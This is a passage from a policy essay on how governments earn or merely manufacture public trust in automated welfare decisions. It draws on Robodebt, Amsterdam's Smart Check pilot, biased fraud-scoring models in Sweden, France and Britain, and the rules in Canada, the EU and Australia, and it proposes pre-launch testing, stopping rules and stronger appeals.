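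Experiments provide better causal evidence on whether distrust spreads from one system to another. Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023), in *Algorithmic Transference*, told 3,724 participants across 13 experiments about mistakes by a government AI system or a human official. Participants generalised from one AI system to another more than from one official to another, because they thought of AI systems as more alike. They were reacting to short descriptions, so the experiments do not establish that Robodebt harmed other Australian agencies.

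Such distrust can be partly warranted. Agencies that share a minister, a legal culture and a savings target may well repeat each other's mistakes, but some programs may have nothing in common except that people call them AI. Even the OECD attributes the Dutch scandal to an algorithm that led to false accusations against 26,000 families, although officials and the "all or nothing" rule caused most of the harm. Someone who accepts that account might distrust a carefully tested risk model and overlook an equally harsh rule that people apply by hand.

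### What raises trust in experiments?

Explanations often raise trust without showing that it is deserved. In *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) gave people made-up cases in which an algorithm had contributed to a refused visa or a suspicion of welfare fraud. Giving reasons for the decision increased perceived trustworthiness more than making the algorithm open to inspection did, though the effects differed between the two cases. Real claimants can sometimes check a reason against their payslips, but the participants had nothing to check it against, so a plausible but false reason would probably have had the same effect.

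In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband and colleagues (2019) tested explanations with no content. Thirty people used a prototype app that recommended meals. Some saw no explanation, some saw a real one, and others saw a statement worded like an explanation that didn't say why the app had chosen the meal. People trusted the app about as much with the empty explanations as with the real ones.

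This was a small study of a minor decision, and an older experiment gives a reason for caution. In *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978), a person asked to go ahead of others at a photocopier. When the person had five pages, 60 per cent agreed without being given a reason, and 93 per cent agreed when the person added "because I have to make copies". With 20 pages, 24 per cent agreed with or without this empty reason. A demand for $2,400 is more like the 20 pages, since the claimant has good cause to read it closely. Empty reasons may work better on the wider public, who have nothing at stake in the debt.

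An explanation can also hide a fault that an expert would care about. In "How do I fool you?", Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) built a model for bail decisions that used race and gender, then wrote explanations that closely matched its results but left out both factors. People with legal training were more willing to trust the model after reading these explanations.

In an online experiment, Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020), in *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, found that people rated an algorithm as fairer when it decided in their favour. A favourable decision affected their ratings more than learning that the algorithm was very biased against particular groups. An agency could therefore become more popular by approving doubtful claims, while an accurate fraud check would annoy the people it correctly caught.

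The same tendency makes satisfaction surveys poor at detecting serious errors. Suppose a program decides 100,000 claims and wrongly refuses 2,000. A random survey of 1,000 claimants would include only about 20 of the people wrongly refused. If everyone else was satisfied, the agency could report 98 per cent satisfaction.

By contrast, a right of appeal could protect people but seems to do little to improve their attitudes. In the earlier version of their research, Dong and colleagues told some British participants that claimants could seek redress for an unfair refusal. Participants believed this, but their preference between the AI program and a public servant did not change. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025), a press release about the published study, reports a slight increase in trust. Participants knew that an appeal route existed but would have had to guess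 whether it worked.

A bad system could produce nearly all these effects. It can give an empty or misleading explanation, decide in someone's favour by mistake, and offer an appeal that takes years. The main exception comes from Dong and colleagues' experiments, where people became less willing to let the AI program decide as the number of false refusals rose. In the UK, the trade-offs that made people more averse to the program also tended to lower their trust in the government. The experiments resemble Jacovi and Miller's test for warranted trust, and they suggest that people adjust their trust to a system's performance when they have a clear and truthful error rate, which claimants seldom get.

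### Trust as a means to adoption

Official strategies often describe trust as valuable for what it allows governments to do. Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, told parliament in January 2025 that "to take the public with us we must inspire confidence". The Tony Blair Institute's *What the UK Thinks About AI* is subtitled "Building Public Trust to Accelerate Adoption". The OECD's *Drivers of trust over time* argues that trusted governments can carry out reforms more easily and with less enforcement.

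Wanting public trust for practical reasons is acceptable if the government earns it. The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Public attitudes to data and AI*, a British government survey of more than 5,000 people, refers to the need to "earn and sustain public confidence". The OECD calls for clear accountability, redress and continuous monitoring. These measures would protect people even if an agency adopted them only to win trust.

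When reassuring people is easier than improving the system, an agency can gain trust it hasn't earned. If a friendlier letter raises confidence by ten points and a proper audit raises it by two, an agency whose goal is adoption will choose the letter. It may also avoid the audit because finding errors could lower confidence. Human Services had a similar incentive when it withheld legal advice from the Ombudsman.

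Public trust in government AI could rise without being earned even if no one is dishonest. The OECD describes popular uses of AI, such as better public services, as a "lower-risk entry point" where governments can build trust before expanding into more sensitive areas. Starting there is prudent, because mistakes do less harm and staff can learn from them. But a chatbot's success at booking appointments is little evidence that another program can identify fraud. If people trust the fraud program because they liked the chatbot, they would trust it just as much if it were bad at identifying fraud.

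Laws can also produce unearned trust when people know little about them. In Gillespie and colleagues' statistical model, the strongest predictor of trust in AI was a combination of confidence in the institutions using it and a belief that current laws were adequate. Yet 83 per cent of people were unaware of any law or policy on AI in their country, while 43 per cent thought existing safeguards were sufficient. At least 26 per cent must therefore have thought the safeguards were sufficient without knowing of any such law or policy. Telling people that strong rules exist might raise trust even if nobody enforces them.

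### Trustworthy or acceptably risky?

One stated purpose of the European Union's AI Act is to promote the uptake of AI that is trustworthy and centred on people. AI counts as high-risk under the Act if public authorities use it to assess eligibility for essential benefits. The maker of such a system has to reduce its risks to an acceptable level and then attach a CE mark, which Europeans know from toys and kettles.

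Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI Act*, argue that the Act confuses trustworthiness with acceptable risk. After reviewing research on trust in public sector AI, they conclude that the EU has a simplistic idea of trust and is overselling what its regulation can achieve. They doubt that the EU will succeed in engineering citizens' trust, and warn that people might trust AI systems more or less than those systems deserve.

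A regulator might accept a fraud model that falsely accuses one claimant in 1,000 because it saves enough public money to justify the harm, but the accused claimant never agreed to that exchange. A risk assessment of the software also may not cover what the claimant needs to know, such as whether the agency will admit a mistake and how quickly it will return the money. The departments that ran Robodebt failed most seriously on honesty, which no estimate of the program's error rate would have measured.

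The EU's AI Act could make AI systems more trustworthy by lowering their risk of harm, which is part of competence. Product safety rules have made everyday goods safer in the same way, without requiring shoppers to study them. But faults in a welfare system can be harder to notice than faults in a kettle, because claimants may never find out that a debt was false.

Another reply to critics of trust-building is that unwarranted distrust harms people too. Suppose a council's program correctly identifies 10,000 pensioners who are missing out on a £300 heating payment, and the council writes to them. If 3,000 ignore the letter because they distrust automated offers, they lose £900,000 between them. The OECD counts such losses among the "risks of inaction". Dong and colleagues add that fear of a false fraud accusation could stop eligible people from applying for benefits.

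This is a good reason to correct false beliefs about a system that works. It doesn't justify raising confidence before anyone knows whether the system works, because the same campaign would persuade people to accept a bad one. The harm from distrust also depends on the decision. A pensioner who distrusts a genuine offer loses money, but if someone distrusts a genuine debt claim, the agency can usually still collect the debt after some delay.

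### Evidence or only reassurance?

A useful way to judge any measure meant to build trust is to ask whether a bad system could have it too:

| Measure | Could a bad system have it? | What it gives citizens |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics principles | Yes. An agency can publish them and carry on as before. | Reassurance |
| A label or quality mark | Yes, if makers award it to themselves or almost everyone passes. | Reassurance, unless independent testers refuse it to bad systems |
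| A warm chatbot tone | Yes. Politeness costs the same whether the answer is right or wrong. | Reassurance |
| A public register of systems | Yes. An entry can accurately describe a harmful system. | Evidence that the system exists, but little about how well it works |
| Published error rates | Yes, but an honest figure would expose it. | Evidence, if outsiders can check the figure |
| Appeal rights | Yes. The right may exist only on paper. | Protection if appeals work, and evidence if the agency publishes the results |

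Measures that reassure people can still be worthwhile. A polite chatbot is better than a rude one, and staff can hold managers to published principles. These measures become a problem when an agency offers them in place of evidence.

Surveys don't reliably show which safeguards provide evidence that an AI system deserves trust. Gillespie and colleagues asked people what would make them more willing to trust one. Monitoring the system's accuracy and training the staff who use it would each sway 84 per cent. Assurance by an independent third party would sway the fewest, 74 per cent, though it may be the only one of the three that an agency cannot control. The question about monitoring also didn't specify the results, and monitoring can reveal that a system is unreliable. When Michigan's unemployment agency finally checked its automated fraud findings, most were wrong.

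Chaney's respondents had similar priorities. Nearly 85 per cent wanted people to receive a meaningful explanation of automated decisions, but only about 65 per cent wanted the government to publish how each system works, including its test results. The lower support for publication is understandable, since most people would never read such details. They would still benefit when a welfare lawyer or a journalist used them to find a mistake that no explanation of a single decision revealed.

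A published error rate can raise trust without justifying it if the agency chooses how to calculate it. Stuart Robert, the minister responsible for Robodebt in 2019, defended the scheme with accuracy statistics that the Royal Commission found he knew could not be right. An agency can also make its error rate look small by counting only errors that claimants have proved, or by including thousands of simple payments that were never in doubt. A more useful figure would come from outside reviewers who redo a random sample of the decisions that hurt people, such as debts, refusals and fraud findings. They would need to report results separately for groups who might fare worse, since a system that is right in 98 per cent of cases overall could still be wrong for half of the people with irregular earnings.

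## What should a government have to show before it automates?

Robodebt's officials sent out debt notices and left the recipients to find the mistakes. A government could instead require an agency to justify a program before using it on anyone, and keep it switched off if the justification fails. The agency would need legal authority and valid evidence for every legally relevant fact. It would need results from cases checked by independent reviewers, with separate figures for different groups of people and for the staff whose work the program would take over. It would also have to run a trial in which nobody could lose anything, and decide in advance what results would make it stop.

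### Authority and evidence

Parliament can authorise an agency to make a decision without authorising it to automate that decision. Under Robodebt, the agency lacked even the power to make the decision, because no law allowed debts based on averaged income alone. Australian government departments that want a new law now have written advice on the power to automate, in the *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making*, last updated in March 2026. The note comes from the Office of Parliamentary Counsel, which drafts the government's bills.

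Under the guidance, a program may itself make decisions under legislation only if that legislation expressly authorises it to and sets out which decisions are covered. The guidance separates decisions based on objective criteria from those that require judgement, such as whether someone has made reasonable efforts. A department that wants to automate a decision that requires judgement should first get advice from the Attorney-General's Department. Senate committees will then check whether the program might apply fixed criteria to people whose cases need individual attention.

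The law must also name a person, usually by position, who is responsible for whatever the program decides. This makes it harder for an agency to blame its software. But the head of a department that sends 20,000 notices a week cannot read them all, so naming that person adds no check on individual notices. The requirement for express authority applies only when the program makes the decision, so an agency could avoid the requirement by having an official approve debts that the program recommends.

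Next, the agency should list each fact the law requires and the record that would prove it. A debt like the $2,400 one needs records of each fortnight's earnings, and an accusation of fraud needs evidence of intent.

The Swedish Social Insurance Agency skipped this step when it estimated fraud in a benefit for parents who stay home with sick children. Its staff checked a random sample of applications and found at least one wrongly paid day in 20.2 per cent of them. The agency then counted every application with two or more wrong days as fraud, although nobody had investigated whether the parents meant to cheat. Lighthouse Reports' *How we tested outcome data against six different statistical fairness definitions* calculated that this rule classed nearly a quarter of the applications with mistakes as fraud. A threshold of four days would have reduced the share to just over 6 per cent.

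### How many cases are enough?

Suppose reviewers work out the correct answers for 300 randomly chosen cases from payslips and other original records, without seeing the program's answers, and the program's answers all match theirs. If the program's true error rate is *p*, the chance of finding no errors in the sample is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 1 per cent. The agency can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below about 1 per cent, but it cannot claim a lower limit with the same confidence. For any sample with no errors, dividing three by the number of cases gives approximately this limit.

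At Robodebt's peak of 20,000 notices a week, an error rate of 1 per cent would mean 200 wrong notices a week, or more than 10,000 a year:

| Cases checked | Errors found | Upper limit on the error rate (95% confidence) | Wrong notices a week at that limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% | 200 |
| 300 | 3 | 2.6% | About 510 |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% | 20 |

If each check takes four hours, 300 cases need 1,200 hours, which is less than one officer's working year. Checking 3,000 cases would take seven or eight officers one year. A program meant to carry out hundreds of thousands of reviews could staff that. Robodebt would have needed far fewer checks, because averaging so seldom matched a manual calculation that ten files would have exposed the problem. The department's own comparison did expose it in 2014, but nobody was required to stop the scheme because of the result.

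Random samples often miss rare but severe errors. Suppose a program confuses two people with the same name and date of birth in one of every 5,000 notices, and demands a large debt from the wrong one. If it sent 20,000 notices a week, four people would wrongly receive such a demand each week. A random sample of 300 notices would have a 6 per cent chance of including any of these errors. Reviewers would need to sample about 15,000 to have a 95 per cent chance of finding one.

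Reviewers who suspect this fault can sample the people it is most likely to affect. If all the mix-ups occur among the 1 per cent of people who share a name and birth date with someone else, one in 50 of that group's notices is wrong. A sample of 150 notices from the group would then have a 95 per cent chance of including an error. But reviewers can only target the kinds of error they have thought of, so an agency needs a random sample as well.

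A random sample may also include too few people from a small group to estimate the group's error rate reliably. If a group makes up 5 per cent of claimants, a random sample of 300 will include about 15 of its members. Finding no errors among those 15 would not rule out an error rate of 18 per cent for the group. To show that its program is safe for people with disabilities or recent migrants, an agency has to sample enough people from that group.

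Agencies already know how to do this kind of check. Each year, Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) examines a statistical sample of claims for five or six benefits to estimate the value of fraud and error, according to the National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error*. The department could check a program's debts in the same way.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

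Amsterdam tried to do most of this. Its caseworkers read each welfare application and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records and visit people's homes. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to a city adviser's figures in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a machine-learning model that would take over this first screening from the caseworkers. It was meant to flag fewer people and find a higher share of applications with real errors. The city predicted it would save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people from facing debt collection.

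The model gave each applicant a risk score based on 15 characteristics, such as their assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses, and flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. Its designers left out gender, nationality and age, as well as details such as postcodes, which can reveal ethnicity indirectly. They chose a type of model that lets staff see how much each characteristic adds to a score. But they trained it on 3,400 past investigations, so it could learn any prejudice that had influenced the investigators.

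The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consultants Deloitte all approved the project, but the Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and advocates, objected. The city dropped some of the characteristics in response. In March 2022 the Participation Council still called for an end to the experiment, arguing that scoring everyone was disproportionate because only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent.

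The first trial had no consequences for applicants. The city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and experts reinvestigated those it flagged. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* published the original model's results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
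| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of flagged applicants who were wrongly flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Share of applicants with nothing to investigate who were flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |

Flags on Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrong, yet blameless applicants were much more likely to be flagged if they were not Dutch. Both can be true because, by the labels in the data, about 60 per cent of non-Dutch applications and 47 per cent of Dutch ones deserved investigation. When groups differ like this, an imperfect model cannot make all of these measures equal, so the city had to choose. It tried to equalise the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged, to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. A blameless applicant would have more reason to care about the last row, which gives their chance of being investigated.

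The model was also nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. The city then tested its caseworkers for bias too, which agencies rarely do. The caseworkers, by contrast, were more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women.

To correct the model, the data scientists changed how much each past case counted in its training. Among applications that had deserved investigation, they gave more weight to those from Western nationals and less to those from non-Western nationals. They did the reverse for applications that had not deserved it. Afterwards the gap in wrongful flags almost disappeared, and in internal tests the model appeared 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers.

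The city then used the corrected model on nearly 1,600 new applications in a 2023 pilot, and this time a flag could lead to an investigation. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was hardly any better at finding applications that warranted investigation. The bias had also reversed. Women were now 22 per cent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals more likely than foreigners. Applicants with children also did worse, but the city had not checked for this and learned of it from journalists.

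One likely reason for the extra flags is that more than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of ordinary applicants. A threshold that suited the training data was therefore too low for ordinary applicants. Lighthouse Reports notes that a higher threshold could have fixed that, but the change in the bias is harder to explain.

The project's managers wanted another year to improve the model. In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, told the city council that he was stopping the pilot. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

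### Did the safeguards work?

Most of the safeguards did not work. The expert reviews approved the project, and the corrected model passed its bias test. Only the results from live applications showed that the model was neither fair nor useful. The city kept the harm to a small pilot because it was willing to measure those results and act on them.

Even so, the city could have found the problem without exposing anyone to an unnecessary investigation. The corrected model was in effect a new model, and the city should have tested it on fresh applications without acting on its results, while caseworkers made the real decisions. The city could then also have compared the model with the caseworkers. Lighthouse Reports found that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, which made a direct comparison impossible, but the Pulitzer Center describes a person reviewing each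 application as well.

Chance may explain part of the new bias. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the men and 12.2 per cent of the women. Women would be wrongly flagged 22 per cent more often, but the difference is only about 18 people. A gap at least that large would appear in roughly one trial in six even if the model treated men and women alike. The real numbers may differ, but a pilot of this size could not have proved either that the model was biased against women or that it was fair.

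The outcome therefore depends on who carries the burden of proof. If critics had to prove discrimination, the city could have kept using Smart Check for another year. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, conceded that the city could not "definitely" say the model was not discriminating. If the agency has to justify the system, that is enough reason to stop. Groot Wassink's decision to stop was right on that basis, even if the bias later turned out to be partly noise.

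The decision still depended on one politician, who told the council he would have found it very difficult to justify a biased algorithm. A less cautious official might have given the managers their extra year. A written stopping rule would reduce that risk. Suppose an agency sends 20,000 notices a week, has reviewers check 100 of them at random, and must pause if they find four or more errors. If the true error rate were 1 per cent, the agency would pause needlessly about once a year. If the rate rose to 5 per cent, the agency would have a 93 per cent chance of pausing within two weeks.

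A rule like this would almost certainly have stopped a program at the Swedish Public Employment Service in its first week. Between 10 and 15 per cent of the program's decisions were probably wrong, according to Wills's AlgorithmWatch article *Sweden*. Officials began to investigate only because they noticed that some expected letters had not appeared.

Amsterdam was less careful about correcting the public record. The City of Amsterdam's *Researchworthiness*, the Smart Check entry in the Dutch algorithm register, marks the model as out of use. But after its last update, in September 2025, the entry still described the model as fairer than the existing process and better than staff at choosing cases, and omitted the results of the pilot that had contradicted both claims.

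### Biased models that outsiders exposed

Amsterdam gave journalists its code and documents when they asked, but other agencies have made critics fight for the evidence. Lighthouse Reports (2023) revealed that Rotterdam used a fraud model with 315 inputs, including age, gender and language skills. The city admitted that it had never tested whether the model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately.

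In 2013 the Swedish Social Insurance Agency introduced a model to choose which parents to investigate. Its supervisory body concluded in 2018 that the model did not treat people equally, but the agency rejected the finding. Journalists later obtained the supervisor's data, which the agency had refused to release. The data covered 5,082 people the model selected in 2017 and 1,047 people the agency chose at random. Women in the random sample had made no more mistakes than men, but the model was over 1.5 times as likely to select women as men. Among parents who had made no mistakes, the model wrongly flagged people with a foreign background 2.4 times as often as others, and people without a degree more than three times as often as graduates.

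The agency replied that a wrongful flag was not a disadvantage, because a human investigator always made the final decision, but the investigation itself can leave a family waiting for money. The fairness test the agency designed was also very hard to fail. The model would generally pass unless it doubled or halved a group's share of cases, or changed that share by more than 30 percentage points. It could pass even if women made up half of all applicants and nearly 80 per cent of those selected. The agency investigated only about 6,000 of 977,730 applications, so the risk to any one parent was small, but that does not justify distributing it so unevenly.

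Sweden's data protection authority began an inspection in June 2025, and the agency stopped using the model during the inspection. Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends 'discriminatory' AI model* reports that the authority closed the case that November without deciding whether the model had been lawful. The agency explained that it wanted to assess the model against the EU's AI Act, and that employers now sent it absence data. Those records are better evidence of whether a parent stayed home than a score based on what similar parents have done.

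France's family benefits agency, Cnaf, calculates risk scores for more than 13 million households every month. In October 2024, 15 organisations challenged the scoring in the country's highest administrative court, and ten more joined them in January 2026. *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (La Quadrature du Net, 2026) reports that low income, unemployment and disability benefits all raised a person's score. La Quadrature du Net is a party to the case, but the French rights ombudsman also supported the claim of discrimination. According to the group, an internal Cnaf study from 2025 supported it too. The study covered both the old model and its replacement, according to a court filing (La Quadrature du Net, 2026).

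Cnaf started using the replacement in January 2026 and published its source code. It had removed nationality, gender and address, but kept income and benefit amounts because it considered using information about people's economic situation unavoidable. Cnaf's *Transparence et garanties éthiques autour de l'algorithme d'appui aux contrôles des CAF* (2026) points out that the model selects only 6.5 per cent of the 2.5 million checks that staff carry out on documents or in person. That is still about 160,000 checks a year. Cnaf adds that checks can also reveal money it owes to families. But the model looks for households likely to have been overpaid by at least €600 over six months, so it is poorly suited to finding those who were underpaid.

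Choosing cases at random is a simpler alternative, which Cnaf's ethics committee discussed in November 2025. According to the meeting notes (Cnaf, 2025), the agency would find it hard to avoid a debate about random selection, or at least about justifying its targeting very rigorously. Random checks would spread the burden evenly but find fewer errors per check. An agency could check some cases at random, which would also give it the unbiased data it needs to test a model.

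Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has used a model since 2021 to look for fraud in requests for Universal Credit advances, which are loans to new claimants waiting for their first payment. The Public Law Project complained in *DWP's annual report leaves many questions about AI and automation unanswered* that the department had told parliament its fairness analysis did not raise "any immediate concerns" but had not published the results. An analysis from February 2024 that the group obtained under freedom of information law showed statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP 'fairness analysis' reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*.

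These disparities could be statistically significant and still be small. The model scores about a million people a year, according to Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions' Rights at Risk*. With that many cases, even a difference between referral rates of 5.0 per cent for one group and 5.2 per cent for another would be significant. The size of the disparities matters more than their significance, and so does whether the people referred had done anything wrong.

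The department has since published a fuller assessment, DWP's *UC Advances model fairness assessment July 2025* (2025), which calls the analysis "experimental". In it, the department weighs any disparities against the amount of fraud, the safeguards and the delay to claimants. These factors are reasonable, but the department weighing them also wants to keep the model. In August 2026 a watchdog for the rights of European citizens in Britain closed its inquiry into possible nationality bias without further action, according to IMA's *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026).

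In all three countries, critics had to show that a model was unfair, but the agency held the data they needed. Welfare recipients were in much the same position under Robodebt when they had to disprove a debt.

### What the rules in Canada and Europe require

Canada was earlier than most countries to require federal departments to assess automated systems before using them. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires a department to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the results before it puts a system into production, and to update the assessment when the system's functions change. The assessment is a questionnaire whose answers place the system at one of four impact levels. According to a summary by the law firm Osler, higher levels bring stricter duties, which can include outside expert review, more human involvement and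 extra training.

The Directive also covers programs that only support an official's decision. The Government of Canada's *Overview 4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* lists launching an investigation into someone's conduct as one example of a decision. A Canadian department would therefore find it hard to argue, as the Swedish agency did, that choosing whom to investigate does no harm by itself.

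The questionnaire mainly covers how much damage a system could do and what precautions the department has taken. A department could answer every question truthfully about a program that is wrong 10 per cent of the time. The Directive requires departments to test for bias and monitor results, but it sets no error rate at which they must stop using a system. It also applies only to the federal government, while provinces run most of Canada's social assistance.

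The EU's AI Act classes systems as high-risk if they are used to assess eligibility for benefits or to reduce or reclaim them. The maker must test the system, examine its training data for bias and state how accurate it is. Before first using the system, a public authority must assess the risks to people's fundamental rights and plan what to do if something goes wrong. These duties have been postponed and will apply from December 2027.

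The Act does not specify how accurate a system must be, and makers of benefit systems usually check their own compliance. It also does not cover purely rule-based systems, so it would probably not apply to a program like Robodebt's, even though that program did more damage than most machine-learning models have.

| | Canada's Directive | EU AI Act | Australia's drafting guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
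| Legal authority to automate | Departments must take legal advice | Left to other law | Express authority if the program itself decides |
| Accuracy | Testing, with no pass mark | An "appropriate" level | No standard |
| Errors by group | Testing for bias | Checks for bias in the data | Named as a risk |
| Comparison with staff | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Trial without consequences | Not required | Not required | Not required |
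| Stopping rule | No set error rate | Suspension if the system presents a serious enough risk, with no set error rate | None |

For current safeguards, the Australian guidance refers departments to the Attorney-General's Department, which could therefore add some of the missing requirements without a new law. But the guidance only helps departments prepare legislation and does not state official policy. Amsterdam learned that its existing process was biased too by comparing Smart Check with its caseworkers, and none of the three instruments would have required that comparison.

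### Are officials held to the same standard?

Jiahao Chen, a consultant who audits algorithms, asked the Pulitzer Center's reporters why people hold AI to a higher standard than human officials. Amsterdam went back to using caseworkers, though its own analysis had found them biased, and has repeatedly postponed a promised report on that bias. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, said that by abandoning the model, the city also chose to accept the old process. British MPs have similarly criticised the DWP for paying too little attention to its own staff's mistakes, according to Civil Service World's *DWP urged to target staff mistakes in fraud-and-error crackdown*.

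This objection is right about the standard. If a program makes fewer and less serious errors than the staff it replaces, an agency that demands perfection from it will harm more people by waiting. Comparing programs with staff also puts alarming figures in context. Fortune's *Denmark's renowned safety net turns into a political battleground* (2024) reported Amnesty International's finding that 90 per cent of the cases opened by one Danish model were not fraud. If only 1 per cent of all claimants were cheating, the model could still have found fraud ten times as often as random selection would. In Britain, the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) reports that staff reviewing claims for a DWP program found 20 per cent of them incorrect in 2024–25, so those staff also spent most of their time on correct claims.

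But the objection is a reason to test officials too, not to exempt programs. Reviewers can check a sample of decisions from each and compare the results. One reason to be stricter with programs is that a program makes the same mistake every time, whereas a hundred caseworkers who misread a rule will probably misread it in different ways, and a colleague may notice.

Testing delays useful tools. Ten officers would need about four weeks to check 300 cases at four hours each. If the tool would have spared 50 people a week from a needless investigation, a four-week delay means 200 such investigations. An agency that skipped the test and launched a flawed debt program at Robodebt's peak rate would send 80,000 notices in the same four weeks. Amsterdam's project took far longer, and the city spent most of that time building and correcting the model. Its estimated cost equals less than three months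 of the savings the city had predicted.

### Decisions that only grant benefits

A government could reasonably ask for less evidence when a program can only approve claims. Suppose the program immediately pays the 70,000 of 100,000 applicants who clearly qualify and passes the rest to officers. A team that would have needed ten weeks to read every claim could finish the remaining 30,000 in three. A wrong approval costs the state some money, but no applicant loses a benefit because of the program. The agency would still need legal authority and would have to check a modest sample of approvals, but it could probably start without a long trial.

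The lighter test is fair only if the approval is final for people who told the truth. For Dutch parents who received the childcare allowance, an easy approval could later turn into a ruinous debt. The agency should also compare waiting times, because the remaining applicants could be worse off if it cuts staff once the program handles the easy claims. If those applicants are mostly people with irregular earnings or poor English, a program that never refuses anyone can still disadvantage them.

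Some programs that appear to grant benefits do not belong in this category. Australia's aged care tool rations limited funding, and Britain's model for Universal Credit advances can delay a loan to someone who has no other money.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised Amsterdam and opposed Smart Check, suggested that the city build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. That would be a much safer place to start, because a person picked by mistake would receive an unnecessary letter and perhaps spend an afternoon on a failed application.

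## How can appeals and outside scrutiny be made to work?

Even thorough tests before launch will miss some faults, and others appear later, when a law changes or employers start sending their records in a new format. Someone then has to find these faults and make the agency correct them. Citizens cannot easily tell whether the agency's staff are honest and careful, so it is safer to design the checks as if the staff might not be.

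Political theorists call this approach institutionalised distrust. It means assuming that officials and systems may fail, and building in checks so that citizens can rely on the system as a whole. In a 1998 essay, the criminologist John Braithwaite argued that people can trust each other more in daily life if their society builds enough distrust into its institutions. For example, if a sports club requires two signatures on every cheque, members who have never met the treasurer can pay their fees without worrying. Claimants could rely on a welfare agency in a similar way if other people had the power, the money and a reason to look for its mistakes. Nearly all the distrust built into Robodebt was directed at claimants.

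### What an appeal needs

In the earlier example of the $2,400 letter, a program counted one employer twice, under its legal name and its trading name. The claimant can spot the duplicated wages if the notice lists every fortnight, employer and amount, but has nothing to check if it gives only the total and the words "undeclared income". Chaney proposes that people receive reasons in plain English, and a technical explanation on request. The reasons have to be about the particular case, because a general description of data matching could be accurate without revealing this mistake.

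The agency should stop collecting a debt once the claimant disputes it. The Robodebt Royal Commission recommended that Services Australia neither start nor continue recovery while someone is disputing a debt, unless a law expressly allows it. If a review takes 90 days and the government pays 4 per cent interest on its own borrowing, delaying collection of a $2,400 debt costs it about $24. Collecting $200 a fortnight during those 90 days would take $1,200 from a claimant who, if the appeal is right, doesn't owe it. A pause doesn't help people appealing against a refusal, since they have no payment to protect. An older person waiting for home care would need temporary support instead, and the government would have to accept that it could not always recover the cost of that support when an appeal failed.

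Many claimants will also need free help. A private lawyer charging $400 an hour would use up the whole $2,400 in six hours, so hiring one makes little sense even if the claimant is certain to win. A legal aid lawyer can justify the time because the result may help other people, as it did when Victoria Legal Aid represented Deanna Amato. The Royal Commission acknowledged the value of this work but recommended only that the government "have regard" to it when next reviewing legal aid funding. It also suggested a national phone line for advocates, which could settle simple errors without a hearing.

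Whoever hears an appeal must be able to replace the decision. Reviewers of aged care assessments seem to lack that power. Chaney says that under a planned tool for the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which funds support for Australians with disabilities, even a tribunal could only tell the agency to assess the person again with the same tool. Chaney wants outside reviewers to be able to remake high-risk decisions themselves.

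Reviews also need a deadline. Chaney considers the current 90-day maximum too long for decisions that could put someone's life at risk. A deadline has little effect if nothing happens when the agency misses it, and even the penalties that Dutch judges imposed for late compensation decisions stopped working as an incentive. For debts, it might work better to cancel the demand if the review isn't finished by the deadline, and let the agency revive it only with new evidence. Some people with real debts would avoid repaying them, but the agency could prevent this by sending no more notices than its staff can review.

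Robodebt continued for years after claimants began winning at the tribunal, partly because nobody published those rulings. The Robodebt Royal Commission recommended that the tribunal's successor publish first-level social security decisions that involve significant points of law. It also wanted Services Australia to identify such cases and alert senior officials to them. Publication would let the next claimant's adviser use the same argument, but each claimant would still have to appeal.

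An appeal that corrects only one person's case is a weak remedy when the same fault affects many people. If double counting has produced 10,000 false debts and 5 per cent of those people appeal and win, the agency cancels 500 debts and keeps the other 9,500. Once a reviewer finds a fault that could affect other people, the agency should have to search for every case like it. For double counting, it could look for pairs of employers with the same business number and the same wages. It would then cancel the debts and send refunds without waiting for anyone to object. To do this, the agency needs a record of which data and which version of the rules produced each decision, which Services Australia did not have for Robodebt.

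An agency would probably fight harder against a claimant whose victory could cancel 10,000 debts. It should be free to challenge a ruling it thinks is wrong, as long as it puts all similar debts on hold in the meantime. It would then want a final answer quickly, whereas the department that ran Robodebt benefited from avoiding one.

### Why appeals cannot measure error

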